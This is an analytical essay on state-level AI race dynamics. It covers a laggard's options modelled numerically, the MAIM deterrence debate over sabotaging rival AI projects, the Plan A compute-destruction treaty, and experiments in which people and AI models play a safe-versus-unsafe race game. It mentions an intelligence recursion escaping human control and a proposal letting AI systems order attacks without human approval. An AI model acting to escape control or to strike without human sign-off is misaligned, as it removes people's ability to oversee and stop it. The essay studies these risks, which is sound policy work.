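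Sport offers some field evidence. A 2009 rule change in judo reduced the penalty for unfairly breaking up an opponent's attack, and Amegashie reports that this became considerably more common, with weaker fighters using it more and stronger ones suffering it more. Spanish football teams committed more fouls after the league raised the reward for a win from two points to three. British jockeys interfered with other horses more often in races where the better horses carried extra weight to make the contest closer. If the same held for AI, copying that narrowed the gap could make both states more willing to attack. The comparison is weak, because a footballer who commits a foul faces a referee with fixed penalties, while a state that attacks another's data centres cannot know how far the retaliation will go.

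The threat of sabotage can also change the leader's behaviour before anyone attacks. Players who expect sabotage try less hard, and the most talented may refuse to compete. In contests with several rounds, some hold back early to avoid becoming a target. Chowdhury and Gürtler treat this reduced effort as a loss when effort is productive, but as a possible gain when effort is wasteful. A leader's rush towards a dangerous system could arguably count as wasteful effort.

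High stakes can also shift effort towards sabotage. In a two-stage model by Amegashie, competitors work harder as the prize grows, but only up to a threshold. Above it, they put all their additional effort into sabotage.

### Six options compared

This example compares the laggard's options using illustrative numbers, not estimates. Winning is worth 1, losing is worth v (the runner-up value), and a catastrophe is worth −0.5, worse than total defeat. The laggard chooses one option, and the leader does not respond.

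| Option | Assumptions | Value if v = 0 | Value if v = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady work | Wins with chance 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.64 |
| Reckless development | Catastrophe with chance 0.15; otherwise wins with chance 0.30 | 0.18 | 0.54 |
| Copying | Wins with chance 0.12; adds 0.1 to v if v is above 0 | 0.12 | 0.74 |
| Open release | Wins with chance 0.10; adds 0.05 to v if v is above 0 | 0.10 | 0.69 |
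| Theft | Succeeds with chance 0.4, then wins with chance 0.35; failure leaves 0.10 and costs 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.65 |
| Sabotage | Succeeds with chance 0.5, then wins with chance 0.40; failure leaves 0.10; retaliation costs 0.10 either way | 0.15 | 0.60 |

Copying raises the runner-up value, v, because a state with a nearly equal model could sell more abroad and defend itself better. Open release raises it by reducing what the leader can charge or withhold. Neither has this effect when v is 0, because second place is then worthless however close it is. Roussel and colleagues describe this case by setting W to 1, and Tan's assumption that the second state gets almost nothing is close to it.

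With v at 0, recklessness comes first:

0.85 × 0.30 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.18

Theft follows at 0.17, sabotage at 0.15 and copying at 0.12. Open release achieves nothing and ties with steady work at 0.10.

With v at 0.6, recklessness falls to last place:

0.85 × (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.6) − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.54

Copying leads at 0.74, followed by open release at 0.69, theft at 0.65, steady work at 0.64 and sabotage at 0.60. If it avoids catastrophe, a reckless state is still three times as likely to win as one that works steadily. But a state gets the consolation prize only if it loses safely, which happens 90 percent of the time with steady work and 59.5 percent of the time with recklessness. Raising that prize, v, to 0.6 therefore adds 0.54 to the value of steady work and 0.36 to that of recklessness.

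### How much the rankings depend on the numbers

Recklessness is narrowly the best option when v is 0, and small changes would displace it. If the expected loss from retaliation were 0.05 instead of 0.10, sabotage would be worth 0.20 and would rank first. Theft would rank first if its chance of success rose from 0.40 to 0.44, or if a catastrophe were worth −0.6 instead of −0.5. A state that considered a catastrophe no worse than defeat would value recklessness at 0.255, well above every other option. So a desperate state won't necessarily choose recklessness, but its choice depends heavily on how bad it considers a catastrophe.

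When v is at its higher value of 0.6, copying's clear lead depends on the 0.1 it adds to v. Without that bonus, copying would be worth 0.65, about the same as theft and barely more than steady work. A state with little hope of turning copied models into sales, influence or security would therefore have much less reason to copy. Recklessness does worse than steady work whenever v is above about 0.26, whatever one assumes about copying or release.

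The comparison also unrealistically applies the full bonus as soon as v, the value of second place, rises above 0. Copying is then worth about 0.21, so recklessness is best only if second place is worth nothing. More plausibly, the two bonuses would grow in proportion to v, reaching 0.1 for copying and 0.05 for release when v is 0.6. In that case, recklessness is best when v is below about 0.05, theft is best between about 0.05 and 0.22, and copying is best above that.

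In this version, if perfect security ruled out theft, recklessness would be the laggard's best option up to a v of about 0.14. If the leader also prevented copying, that limit would rise to about 0.19, and just above it the best option would be sabotage. Security that protects the leader's advantage could thus push a fairly desperate rival towards more dangerous choices. A rival comfortable in second place, with v at 0.6, would instead choose open release if it could neither steal nor copy.

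Sabotage gains less over steady work when the prize spread is smaller. It raises the chance of winning from 0.10 to an average of 0.25, so before retaliation it is worth 0.15 × (1 − v) more than steady work, which is 0.15 when v is 0 but only 0.06 when v is 0.6. If retaliation subtracts 0.10 from the payoff, sabotage beats steady work only when v is below one third. When v is 0.6, even sabotage with no risk of retaliation would be worth 0.70, less than copying with its bonus.

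### Combinations, timing and the leader's response

In the example, the laggard can choose only one option, but a real state could steal the leader's weights and then develop them recklessly. Whether theft would replace recklessness depends on whether the two are substitutes, meaning that using one reduces what the other adds, or complements, meaning that using one increases what the other adds.

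Suppose recklessness adds 20 percentage points to the chance of winning without a catastrophe, whether or not the state has stolen weights. When v is 0, recklessness adds 0.08 to the value of steady work. It adds only 0.04 after a successful theft, so theft and recklessness are substitutes. But 0.04 is still a gain, so the state would cut safety even after stealing the weights. A state that planned from the start to do both would get 0.235, more than from either alone.

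Stolen weights could also make recklessness more productive, for example by letting a state with few tests and many chips rush straight to a stronger successor. If that doubled the thief's chance of winning from 0.35 to 0.70, recklessness would add 0.17 instead of 0.08. Theft and recklessness would then be complements, meaning that theft would make a reckless project more attractive. But when v is 0.6, the thief would still do better to develop the stolen model carefully in both cases.

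When v is 0.6, a state that only copies gets 0.74, and one that also releases its models openly gets 0.78 if it receives both bonuses. At that value of v, copying adds about 0.10 to the value of steady work, while sabotage adds 0.06 before any retaliation. A state would therefore lose more than it gained if its attack cut off its access to the leader's models.

The order of events also matters. Suppose a catastrophe is worth −1, v is 0, and recklessness again adds 20 points. A state that tried theft first would develop carefully if the theft succeeded and cut safety if it failed, so in some cases theft could only delay recklessness. Fudenberg and Koh's model also includes a delay before deployment, and a state can't copy a system through a public service until that delay ends. By then, it might already have chosen a riskier course.

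The leader would also act to protect its lead. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) lists distillation, weight theft and attacks among the reasons a leader may struggle to build a large advantage, but calls none of them conclusive. Developers might use AI to secure their systems against cyberattacks. AI that rapidly improved its successors could also open a gap too quickly for a rival to close, though with a greater risk of losing control.

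A leader might respond to copying by cutting its own safety margins to stay ahead, as in the model by Armstrong and colleagues. This could expose both states to an added risk of catastrophe, even if the laggard copied to avoid gambling itself. With v at 0.6, copying remains better than steady work only if the added risk is below about 8 percent.

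## Threats and attacks on the leader's projects

In the comparison of six options, sabotage did best when second place was worth little and retaliation was mild. Whether a real state would attack a rival's AI project depends on what it could see of the project, how much damage it could do and how the rival would respond. A state might also gain from threatening an attack it never carries out.

### Mutual assured AI malfunction

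*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) makes the best-known argument that states will sabotage each other's AI projects. Dan Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, a research organisation. Eric Schmidt used to run Google, and Alexandr Wang ran the data company Scale AI when the paper came out. They named their idea mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after mutual assured destruction (MAD), in which nuclear powers refrain from attacking because each could destroy the other in retaliation.

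The argument is that a state close to building superintelligence could dominate every rival if it keeps control of the system. If it loses control, the system endangers everyone, including countries that had no part in building it. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project whichever outcome they expect.

Trailing states also have the means to threaten or attack the leader's projects. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a later reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that advanced AI needs billions of dollars' worth of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground. They describe security at most AI laboratories as lax and think powerful states could block supplies of the best chips for months or years.

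Hendrycks and colleagues describe a ladder of increasingly serious measures. A state begins with espionage, to learn what its rival is building. It can then sabotage the project covertly, through hackers or insiders. If that fails, it can launch open cyberattacks, and then strike data centres with conventional weapons. The top rungs are wider hostilities and threats against targets unrelated to AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think the lower rungs would probably be enough.

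Hendrycks and colleagues expect these threats and attacks to produce restraint. A government has little to gain from starting a project that it believes rivals will disable before completion, so each state would continue with ordinary AI but not bid for dominance. This would not require a treaty, as long as governments understood their situation. They still recommend steps to make the standoff safer, such as building data centres away from cities and telling rivals which projects would provoke an attack.

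Hendrycks and Khoja most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", which they define as fully autonomous AI research and development, unlike today's research, in which AI assists people. It could both open a large lead quickly and escape human control.

### Why a declining state might attack first

The idea that a state might attack a rival before it grows too strong is much older than AI. The political scientists James Fearon and Robert Powell explained why such a war can happen even when both governments are rational and well informed.

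War is wasteful, so two states should usually be able to find a settlement that both prefer to fighting. If each would have an even chance of winning everything, they could divide it equally and avoid the losses of a war. But the settlement has to last, and a state that is about to become much stronger can promise to honour it and then demand more once it has the power. Its rival knows this and may prefer to fight while it still has a good chance of winning.

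Suppose the laggard would have a 50 percent chance of winning a war today, but only a 10 percent chance once the leader has its new AI system. The stakes are worth 1 this year and 9 over all later years. War now is worth 0.5 × 10 = 5 to the laggard, minus its losses from the fighting. To keep the peace, the leader could give up everything this year, worth 1. In later years it would concede only what the laggard could win by force, about a tenth of the 9, or 0.9. The best peace the leader can offer is therefore worth 1.9, and the laggard attacks unless its losses from the fighting would exceed 3.1.

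If the laggard's chance of winning fell only to 45 percent, the same generous peace would be worth 1 + 0.45 × 9 = 5.05, and the states could avoid war. Bargaining fails when power shifts greatly and rapidly, as it would if one state gained a decisive advantage in AI. A leader could hardly reassure its rivals by promising to use superintelligence peacefully. Hendrycks and Khoja doubt that such a promise from the United States would reassure Russia, for example. *Against racing to AGI*, by Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, lists preventive war as one of five catastrophic risks from AI and describes it as especially plausible when a state cannot commit in advance not to dominate others.

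The same reasoning shows two ways the states could avoid war. First, war could be worse for the laggard than decline. If the laggard in the example expected nuclear retaliation and scored it at 20, it would accept its weaker position. Second, the states could bargain over the AI project itself. If the leader stopped building the system and let its rival verify this, it would not need to promise anything about how it would use the system, and the laggard's chance of winning would stay at 50 percent.

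Preventive war also makes less sense if AI does not bring a decisive advantage. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that the losers could then resist the winner, at least jointly, and might eventually catch up. In *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, Wildeford and Oscar Delaney grant for the sake of argument that an unopposed project would lead to world domination, but they doubt it, partly because the United States and China are only months apart. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into a huge one. Nobody has seen a recursion, so a government would have to decide whether to attack based on a forecast.

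### Seeing the threshold in time

A laggard that plans to intervene at the last moment has to know when that moment is. Large projects are hard to conceal completely. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) note that a rival could watch energy use, construction, supply chains and the movements of researchers. They think China would probably realise that the United States was close to superintelligence.

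Those signs are better evidence of a project's size than of what it is doing. A data centre that serves chatbots may look much the same from outside as one where AI systems are designing their successors. To tell them apart, the laggard would need sources inside the company or access to its systems.

Even good intelligence could produce many false alarms. Suppose that 1 in 20 suspicious projects is near the threshold, and that a spy agency correctly flags 90 percent of those but also wrongly flags 10 percent of the others. Only about a third of the flagged projects would be near the threshold, so a government that attacked every one would mostly be attacking projects that were not near it.

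Among MAIM's critics, Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, warned that states might attack too early on poor intelligence, and Jason Ross Arnold warned that sudden advances could catch states by surprise. Hendrycks and Khoja agree that these dangers are real but argue that the race for superintelligence would create them with or without MAIM. That is a fair answer to the charge that MAIM creates the problem, but their proposed remedy, inspections and other forms of transparency, makes MAIM depend on cooperation that rivals have not yet agreed to. Until rivals agree, a leader that fears sabotage has an added reason to hide its progress.

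Critics also disagree with Hendrycks and Khoja about how much time there would be to respond. David Abecassis, another critic, argues that a recursion could finish in days or weeks, leaving rivals no time to act. Hendrycks and Khoja say that in most projections it would take months to years. That would give a government time to gather evidence, issue a warning and then intervene. If Abecassis is right, the government would have to attack well before the recursion started, when the evidence was weaker and the attack harder to justify.

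A trailing state might also fail to act because its leaders do not take superintelligence seriously. Rendall and colleagues expect this of policymakers generally, and Wildeford, Delaney and Abecassis doubt that states have the necessary foresight. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence agencies routinely spy on rivals' technology and prepare cyberattacks. A state would therefore probably have options ready, but a political leader would still have to decide to use them.

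### How clear the threshold is

Wildeford contrasts MAIM with nuclear deterrence, where the trigger for a response is a nuclear attack, which is unmistakable. AI research has no trigger that clear, because a company can automate its work one task at a time, with people checking less and less of it, and two governments could reasonably disagree about when the process became fully autonomous.

In *Refining MAIM*, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of superintelligent AI, tests the proposal against the usual conditions for deterrence. In its framework, the state making the threat must communicate a clear red line and credibly threaten consequences for crossing it. MIRI finds that MAIM in its current form falls short of the conditions for stable deterrence.

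Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion is a usable red line and that deterrence can work without a precise one. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said exactly how destructive it would have to be, yet no rival has taken down the American power grid. Law also relies on vague words such as "reasonable". Continuing talks could clarify what each side would tolerate, and if talks failed, a state could use limited sabotage to signal that a rival had gone too far.

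The power grid is an imperfect comparison. Rivals may have left it alone for reasons unrelated to the nuclear threat. Taking down a grid is also a single deliberate act, so a government can easily avoid crossing the line. An AI company approaches its line by continuing ordinary, profitable work, and it may cross without noticing or sincerely deny that it has crossed. Leaving the line vague could make the leader more cautious, but it could also lead the laggard to attack a project that the leader considered harmless.

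### How much time an attack would buy

If a state is six months behind, delaying the leader's project by three months would halve the gap. Delaying it by a year would put the trailing state six months ahead, and the former leader would then have the same reason to attack. An attack does little good if the trailing state cannot use the time it gains. A state whose projects are years behind would have to repeat the attack or use the delay to negotiate.

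If China destroyed half of America's AI computing power, America would still have about 8 times as much as China, down from about 16 times. China would have to destroy about 94 percent of it to reach equality by destroying hardware alone. An attack of the same size could do more damage if it hit the few sites that run the most advanced project, unless America could quickly move the project elsewhere.

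A project also has model weights and research findings, which can survive the loss of its hardware. Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* considers a state that copies these to a safe place before its rival destroys its data centres. The state would lose chips and time but could resume where it left off, with a head start in the race to rebuild. An attack on the supply of new chips might therefore cause a longer delay than one on existing data centres, though it would also harm many more companies and countries, possibly including the attacker.

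The war between Iran and the United States and Israel has shown that data centres are vulnerable to attack. In March 2026, Amazon reported that drones had struck two of its facilities in the United Arab Emirates and that a nearby strike had damaged a third in Bahrain. The company described structural damage, loss of power and water damage from firefighting. It expected a prolonged recovery and advised customers to move their work to other regions.

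These were commercial cloud facilities in a war that had already begun, so the strikes are poor evidence of whether a state would start a war over AI. They indicate that fairly cheap weapons can put a modern data centre out of action for some time. Amazon's advice to customers illustrates why an AI project might be damaged less than the building, since anyone with copies of their data and spare capacity elsewhere could carry on.

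### Surviving retaliation

Katzke and Futerman think a trailing state might risk attacking a nuclear-armed leader. Full-scale nuclear retaliation would be as bad for the trailing state as letting the leader build superintelligence, but the leader would not want a nuclear war either. The trailing state might therefore judge that it could carry out a limited attack without it escalating. Cyber and conventional weapons make such an attack more tempting because they seem less likely to provoke an all-out response.

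Katzke and Futerman mention a war game about AI races in which states that were falling behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The players faced no real consequences, so their aggression is weak evidence of how governments would act. It does suggest that people who believe AI could give a state a decisive advantage see war as a natural next step.

A trailing state could reduce the risk of retaliation by keeping its role in an attack secret. Wildeford and Delaney list uncertain attribution as one of MAIM's weaknesses compared with nuclear deterrence, which requires a state to know whom to retaliate against. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM does not need attribution, because it aims to disable a dangerous project and the prospect of sabotage can deter a leader regardless of who would carry it out. Secrecy still has drawbacks for the trailing state. A leader that mistakes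 sabotage for a technical fault will repair the fault and continue, and a leader that does not know who attacked it does not know whom to negotiate with.

A laggard's ability to attack depends little on its ability to build AI. Hendrycks and Khoja suggest that a state with a weak domestic AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their best models. Such a state has missiles and hackers but no realistic chance of winning the race by developing AI recklessly. China is close behind the leader, so it has a better chance of winning through its own laboratories, and it would lose more if an attack led to the destruction of its data centres.

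### Projects that are harder to attack

The leader could weaken the threat over time by protecting its projects, but Hendrycks and colleagues think it would struggle to do so soon. They estimate that an underground data centre would take three to five times as long to build as an ordinary one and would raise a project's cost into the hundreds of billions of dollars. Cooling it and replacing its chips would be difficult, and it would still be vulnerable to cyberattacks and treacherous insiders. The leader might also lose its lead during the years spent building underground.

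These obstacles could shrink if a government were willing to spend on AI at wartime levels. The leader could also spread its work over more sites, so that no single strike would stop it. Either step would give the laggard a reason to attack before the protection was complete. In Fearon and Powell's terms, hardening is another shift in power that the leader cannot credibly promise not to exploit.

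For this reason Hendrycks and Khoja advise states not to harden their projects in ways that rivals could see as a drastic escalation. They would take it as evidence of hostile intentions if a state did so anyway while refusing to negotiate. But a leader also has to protect its model weights from criminals and spies, and a foreign government may not be able to tell those defences from preparation for a bid for dominance.

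Katzke and Futerman argue that if spies can steal the leader's research and model weights, its rivals can keep pace and it gains little from racing, but if security prevents the theft, its rivals may attack instead. Extreme security also tends to concentrate a project in a few places, which makes it more vulnerable to a single strike. As in the worked comparison, better security could therefore push a trailing state towards a more dangerous choice.

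According to Katzke and Futerman, a leader can race without a serious risk of war only if its rivals don't understand what superintelligence would mean, it deceives them about its progress, or they believe they can still win. They consider such ignorance inconsistent with the reasons for racing, and successful deception unlikely. For rivals to believe they can still win, the race must be so close that neither side has time for safety. If Katzke and Futerman are right, a laggard with a good chance of winning is less likely to attack but more likely to develop AI recklessly.

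### What a threat can achieve without an attack

To attack successfully, a trailing state needs to find the right target, do damage that lasts long enough and survive the response. A threat can succeed even if all three are uncertain, as long as the leader considers the risk too great, but it can also fail when an attack would have worked.

Rehman and colleagues explain how a threat to attack the leader's project can fail to deter the leader. The leader loses its project whether it gives in to the threat or ignores it and suffers an attack, so it may as well try. Suppose a successful bid for dominance is worth 1 to the leader, holding back is worth 0, and the laggard has an 80 percent chance of stopping the bid. If being stopped is also worth 0, the bid has an expected value of 0.2 and the leader goes ahead.

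The laggard could change this calculation by making an attack more damaging or restraint more attractive. If a failed bid also caused the leader losses of 0.5, from wasted investment and damage beyond the project, trying would be worth 0.2 − 0.4 = −0.2 and the leader would hold back. Even without those losses, the leader would hold back if the laggard offered a concession worth 0.3 in return, such as its own restraint. Combining a threat with an offer can therefore work where the threat alone would fail, and the offer does not bring the two states closer to war.

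Hendrycks and Khoja argue that MAIM would be useful even against a leader that threats could not stop. Escalating acts of sabotage would show the leader how seriously its rivals took the matter. Protecting the project would use money that could have paid for research, and threats aimed at the riskiest methods, such as a recursion, might push the leader towards safer ones. These effects would slow a determined leader, but they would also keep the two states in a low-level conflict in which either could misjudge how far the other would go.

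A threat works only if the leader believes it. Once the leader has done what the threat was meant to prevent, the laggard has to decide whether attacking is still in its interest. If the attack would probably fail or bring ruinous retaliation, the leader may expect the laggard to back down. The states also disagree about who would be the aggressor. Rehman and colleagues describe threats to sabotage AI development as unilateral and coercive, while Hendrycks and Khoja regard the pursuit of total dominance as the coercive act and sabotage as self-defence. Hendrycks and Khoja concede that few people yet see building superintelligence as a grave escalation, but they expect that to change as governments understand the stakes. For now, a state that bombed a data centre would have trouble persuading others that it was defending itself.

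### Restraint as a problem of trust

Whether a laggard needs to threaten anyone depends partly on what the leader wants. Those who favour racing often describe it as a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by racing whatever the other does. In a version that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum present to criticise, each state gets a payoff of 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0.

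Katzke and Futerman think the dangers of superintelligence make the race to build it a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers to hold back if the other does. Their illustrative payoffs are 10 for each state if both hold back and 1 if both race. A state that races alone gets 2, and one that holds back alone gets 0. With these payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks there is more than a one in nine chance that its rival will do the same. The prisoner's dilemma has no such threshold, because racing is better whatever the rival does.

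The main difference between the two is how much a state values winning the race alone. Katzke and Futerman rate it low because the winner would risk war, losing control of its AI, and harm to its own political system from the people who controlled the AI. A government that dismissed those risks would still face a prisoner's dilemma. Even one that accepted them might race if it distrusted its rival. In their example, the United States sees a 10 percent chance of losing control if it builds superintelligence, and a 20 percent chance that China will build it if the United States does not. The United States would then build it if it considered Chinese dominance as bad as losing control.

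Katzke and Futerman put most weight on verification, meaning ways for each state to check that the other is keeping an agreement. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also prefer cooperation to racing and add that carefully designed deterrence might help. They argue that racing makes rivals more likely to race, so a state's choice affects the threat it faces. This gives a trailing state reason to consider how the leader will interpret its conduct. If it cuts its safety tests to catch up, it weakens its case for asking the leader to stop.

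### Plan A and threats built into a treaty

MAIM relies on states being able to find and damage projects that their rivals are trying to protect. *AI 2040*, which the forecasting group AI Futures Project published in July 2026, would instead have the United States and China expose their projects to each other. In its main scenario, Plan A, which is a recommendation rather than a prediction, the two governments reach a deal that delays superintelligence from 2030 to 2040.

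Under the deal, each country would move almost all its AI chips to licensed data centres that the other can inspect. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* explains that auditors would check the monitoring equipment and follow new chips as they left the factories. The United States could then be confident that at least 98.5 percent of China's chips were under control.

The data centres would also be easy to attack. In Forethought's account, the United States puts almost all of its data centres in Mongolia and China puts its own in Canada. The chips work only while they receive regular encrypted messages from the other country. If either country finds the other cheating, it can stop the messages and destroy the other's data centres. The plan's name for this is mutually assured compute destruction. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, calls it a version of MAIM.

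The arrangement addresses several weaknesses of MAIM. Inspectors would replace much of the guesswork about what a rival was doing, a treaty would define violations, and neither side could bury its data centres or surround them with defences. The injured state could also respond without bombing, by stopping the messages, unless the cheating state had secretly disabled the mechanism.

Forethought, a research organisation broadly sympathetic to the plan, sees a serious danger in the computing power that would build up during the pause. The deal restrains software but lets the number of chips grow, so total computing power rises about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that ten times as much computing power makes an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, about five times as fast. If the deal broke down in 2033, the explosion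 would therefore run about 25 times as fast as it would have without the deal. If it broke down in 2040, the explosion would run about 600 times as fast. A process that would have taken a year could take two weeks in the first case and less than a day in the second.

A recursion that might take months with today's chips could take days with the chips of the 2030s. At that speed, inspectors who needed several days to confirm a violation would be too late. The cheating state could also use the delay to copy its models elsewhere or prepare to defend its data centres. The AI Futures Project's plan would therefore make Abecassis's dispute with Hendrycks and Khoja more serious.

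Forethought worries most that the cheated state would not carry out the threat. If the United States cheated, China could destroy the American data centres, knowing that the United States would destroy China's in return, or it could join the race and keep its own. The fear of retaliation that stops states from attacking under nuclear deterrence would here stop China from enforcing the deal. To prevent the United States from rebuilding quickly, China would also have to destroy chip factories and much of an economy that by then ran on robots. Forethought suggests letting highly reliable AI systems order the attack without human approval. That would make the threat more believable, but a false alarm could then destroy much of both countries' industry before anyone could intervene.

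Forethought's alternative is to stop the growth of computing power and allow slow progress in software. If a deal were broken, having fewer chips would leave more time to respond. But software progress leaks more easily to secret projects, and getting more capability from limited hardware may require AI that is harder to oversee. In the discussion of the plan, one commenter argued that a much more efficient algorithm could make superintelligence possible on modest hardware. If so, threatening large data centres would no longer be enough under either version.

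*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* objects that Plan A details how the two states could destroy each other's computing power but says almost nothing about how they would make decisions together. A threat can keep both states in an agreement, but they would still have to settle disputes about what the agreement allows, and an unresolved dispute could end in an attack.

The trailing state would gain far more from the deal than from enforcing it. In Forethought's summary of the plan's figures, the United States has 80 percent of the world's AI computing power before the deal and China has 8 percent. By 2040 their shares are 35 and 20 percent, and China also has access to the leading algorithms, which the deal makes public. If the two states then destroyed each other's data centres, they would fall back on chips stored before the deal, and China would again have a tenth as much computing power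 as the United States.

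## Experiments on competitors who fall behind

The formal models and the arguments about deterrence rely on assumptions about how a losing competitor behaves. Researchers have tested some of these assumptions by having people and AI models play a simple AI race game, and by studying athletes who know during a competition that they are behind.

### An AI race for small prizes

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* reports an experiment by Elias Fernández Domingos and The Anh Han, who recruited people online and paired them at random. Each player ran an imaginary company in a race for technological supremacy. In every round, both players chose at the same time between Safe development, which moved their company forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved it 1.5 steps. They then saw each other's choice and position. A race lasted at least five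 rounds, and each round from the fifth on had a 20 percent chance of being the last.

The player who had gone further won 100 points, worth £2, and players who tied split the prize. Each round also paid a small amount, and Unsafe always paid more than Safe. For example, against a rival who chose Safe, Unsafe paid 2.4 points and Safe paid 1.

Unsafe development also carried a risk that the winner would suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of this was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in a third of the rounds had a 20 percent chance of losing everything. A player who lost the race faced no setback.

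Suppose two players in the 60 percent group reach the fifth round after a single Unsafe move, so one of them is half a step ahead. If the race ends with this round, their expected earnings in points are:

| Player's position and choice | Rival plays Safe | Rival plays Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Behind, plays Safe | 4.6 | 4.2 |
| Behind, plays Unsafe | 49.3 | 5.6 |
| Ahead, plays Safe | 93.6 | 49.3 |
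| Ahead, plays Unsafe | 81.9 | 81.6 |

The player who is behind does better by playing Unsafe whatever the rival does, while the player who is ahead does better by matching the rival's choice. The incentive to play Unsafe from behind is weaker in a real race, because the race will probably continue, giving that player time to catch up.

The second column shows that a player who is going to lose anyway earns 5.6 points from Unsafe and 4.2 from Safe, with no risk, because only winners suffer setbacks. Players who were behind may therefore have sometimes chosen Unsafe to earn slightly more money rather than to gamble on winning.

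### What predicted Unsafe choices

Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main hypotheses. They expected that players would choose Safe more often when the maximum risk was 90 percent than when it was 60 percent, and that a player's general attitude to risk would affect how often they chose Unsafe. The data supported neither hypothesis. In the final sample of 338 people, players chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time in both groups. Their attitude to risk, which the researchers measured by asking them to pick one of six lotteries, did not predict their choices.

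The game's payoffs may partly explain the first result. In a five-round race, each additional Unsafe move raises a winner's chance of a setback by 12 percentage points in the 60 percent group and 18 in the 90 percent group, a difference that is small relative to the prize.

Fernández Domingos and Han added the 10 percent group later, because their updated model predicted clearer differences at lower risk. Players in that group chose Unsafe 64 percent of the time, significantly more often than players in the other two groups. But the groups played in different months and came from different places. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group and 23 percent of the 60 percent group. The difference was no longer statistically significant in regressions that adjusted for nationality, age, sex and attitude to risk.

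The researchers found no support for their hypotheses, so they looked for other patterns in 2,888 choices from the second round onwards. In their main analysis, the best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the rival's previous move. Suppose a player would choose Unsafe half the time when the race was level and both players had just played Safe. Under the researchers' fullest model, that player would choose Unsafe about 65 percent of the time if the rival had just played Unsafe, and about 57 percent of the time when a full step behind. A rival gets a full step ahead by playing Unsafe two more times than the player.

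The estimate for position also depends on which variables the model includes. In the fullest model the coefficient is −0.296, meaning that players chose Unsafe less often when they were further ahead. Its p-value is 0.048, just under the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance. When Fernández Domingos and Han left out each player's first-round choice, the coefficient shrank to −0.238 and the p-value rose to 0.113.

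Both estimates apply only after a round in which both players chose Safe. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, those ahead were slightly more likely to choose it again than those behind. In two simpler models that combine all these situations, the coefficient is positive (0.106 and 0.065) but not significant at the usual threshold. One likely reason is that Unsafe moves put a player ahead, so the players ahead include many who favour Unsafe development.

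The researchers had also planned a different type of model in advance, to test the effect of attitudes to risk. In that model, position (coefficient −0.286, p = 0.064) and the rival's last move both fell just short of significance. The strongest predictor was the player's own last move, with people who had just played Unsafe less likely to do so again.

The evidence that falling behind drives unsafe development is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Fernández Domingos and Han call their findings on position and on the rival's moves exploratory and warn against reading them as causal, because both players' earlier choices determine who is behind. Randomly assigning some players to start a step behind would avoid this problem.

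### AI models in the same race

*Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), a follow-up by Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues including Fernández Domingos and Han, had AI models play the game. The main comparison covered seven models: OpenAI's GPT-5-nano and GPT-5.4-nano, three of Google's Gemini Flash models, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5. Each model played 30 two-player races against a copy of itself. In every round it received a description of the rules, positions and previous moves, and replied with its choice.

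Over the first five rounds, people chose Unsafe 56 percent of the time. GPT-5.4-nano came closest to that rate, at 54 percent. The rate was 17 percent for GPT-5-nano, 22 percent for Sonnet 5, 33 percent for Opus 5, and between 73 and 83 percent for the Gemini models.

The models also differed from people in how they responded to risk. Pham and colleagues give results by risk level for five of the models, from 20 players in each group. They also give the predictions of Fernández Domingos and Han's evolutionary model, in which successful strategies spread through a population of players:

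| Share of Unsafe choices | Maximum risk 10% | Maximum risk 60% | Maximum risk 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evolutionary model, standard settings | 99% | 98% | 2% |
| People, from the second round | 64% | 56% | 56% |
| GPT-5-nano | 12% | 15% | 15% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 58% | 50% | 57% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 100% | 72% | 54% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 100% | 80% | 70% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 84% | 71% | 63% |

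The Gemini models became more careful as the risk rose, but they still chose Unsafe more than half the time at 90 percent risk. People showed no sharp switch like the one in the evolutionary model. Opus 5, which is not in the table, came closest to that switch, playing Unsafe almost always at low risk and almost never at high risk.

People also differed more from one another than the models did. Pham and colleagues used a program to group similar races and found eleven common patterns of play, all of which occurred among the human players. GPT-5-nano followed one of three patterns in 95 percent of cases, and Opus 5 always followed one of two.

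The models reacted differently to falling behind. The size of the gap best predicted GPT-5-nano's choices. The rival's last move best predicted Sonnet 5's choices, as it did people's, and the level of risk best predicted the choices of two of the Gemini models. The races provide little evidence of how Opus 5 would react, because its two copies made nearly the same choices and so rarely opened a gap.

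The two OpenAI models also played races with three to five competitors. GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 33 percent of the time when it was last and 20 percent when it was leading or tied for the lead. But when the instructions described the company's head as fond of risk, the pattern reversed, and the model chose Unsafe 50 percent of the time when last and 63 percent when leading. Pham and colleagues suspect this is because a model that often plays Unsafe tends to end up in the lead. GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in any position when the instructions did not mention the head's attitude to risk.

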